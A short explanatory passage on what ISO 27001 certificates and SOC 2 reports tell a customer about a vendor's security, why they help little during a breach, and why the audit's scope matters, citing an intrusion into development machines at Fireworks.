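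Many vendors offer a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing security, or a SOC 2 report, which contains an auditor's opinion on a company's controls. For the more thorough type of SOC 2 report, the auditor tests whether those controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. These documents help a customer rule out vendors that have no orderly way to remove old accounts or handle incidents. They are much less useful during a breach, because the auditor tested a sample of past activity and can't know whether somebody recently copied a key.

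The customer should also check which systems the audit covered. An audit limited to a vendor's customer-facing service would not cover development machines like the ones the intruder entered at Fireworks.
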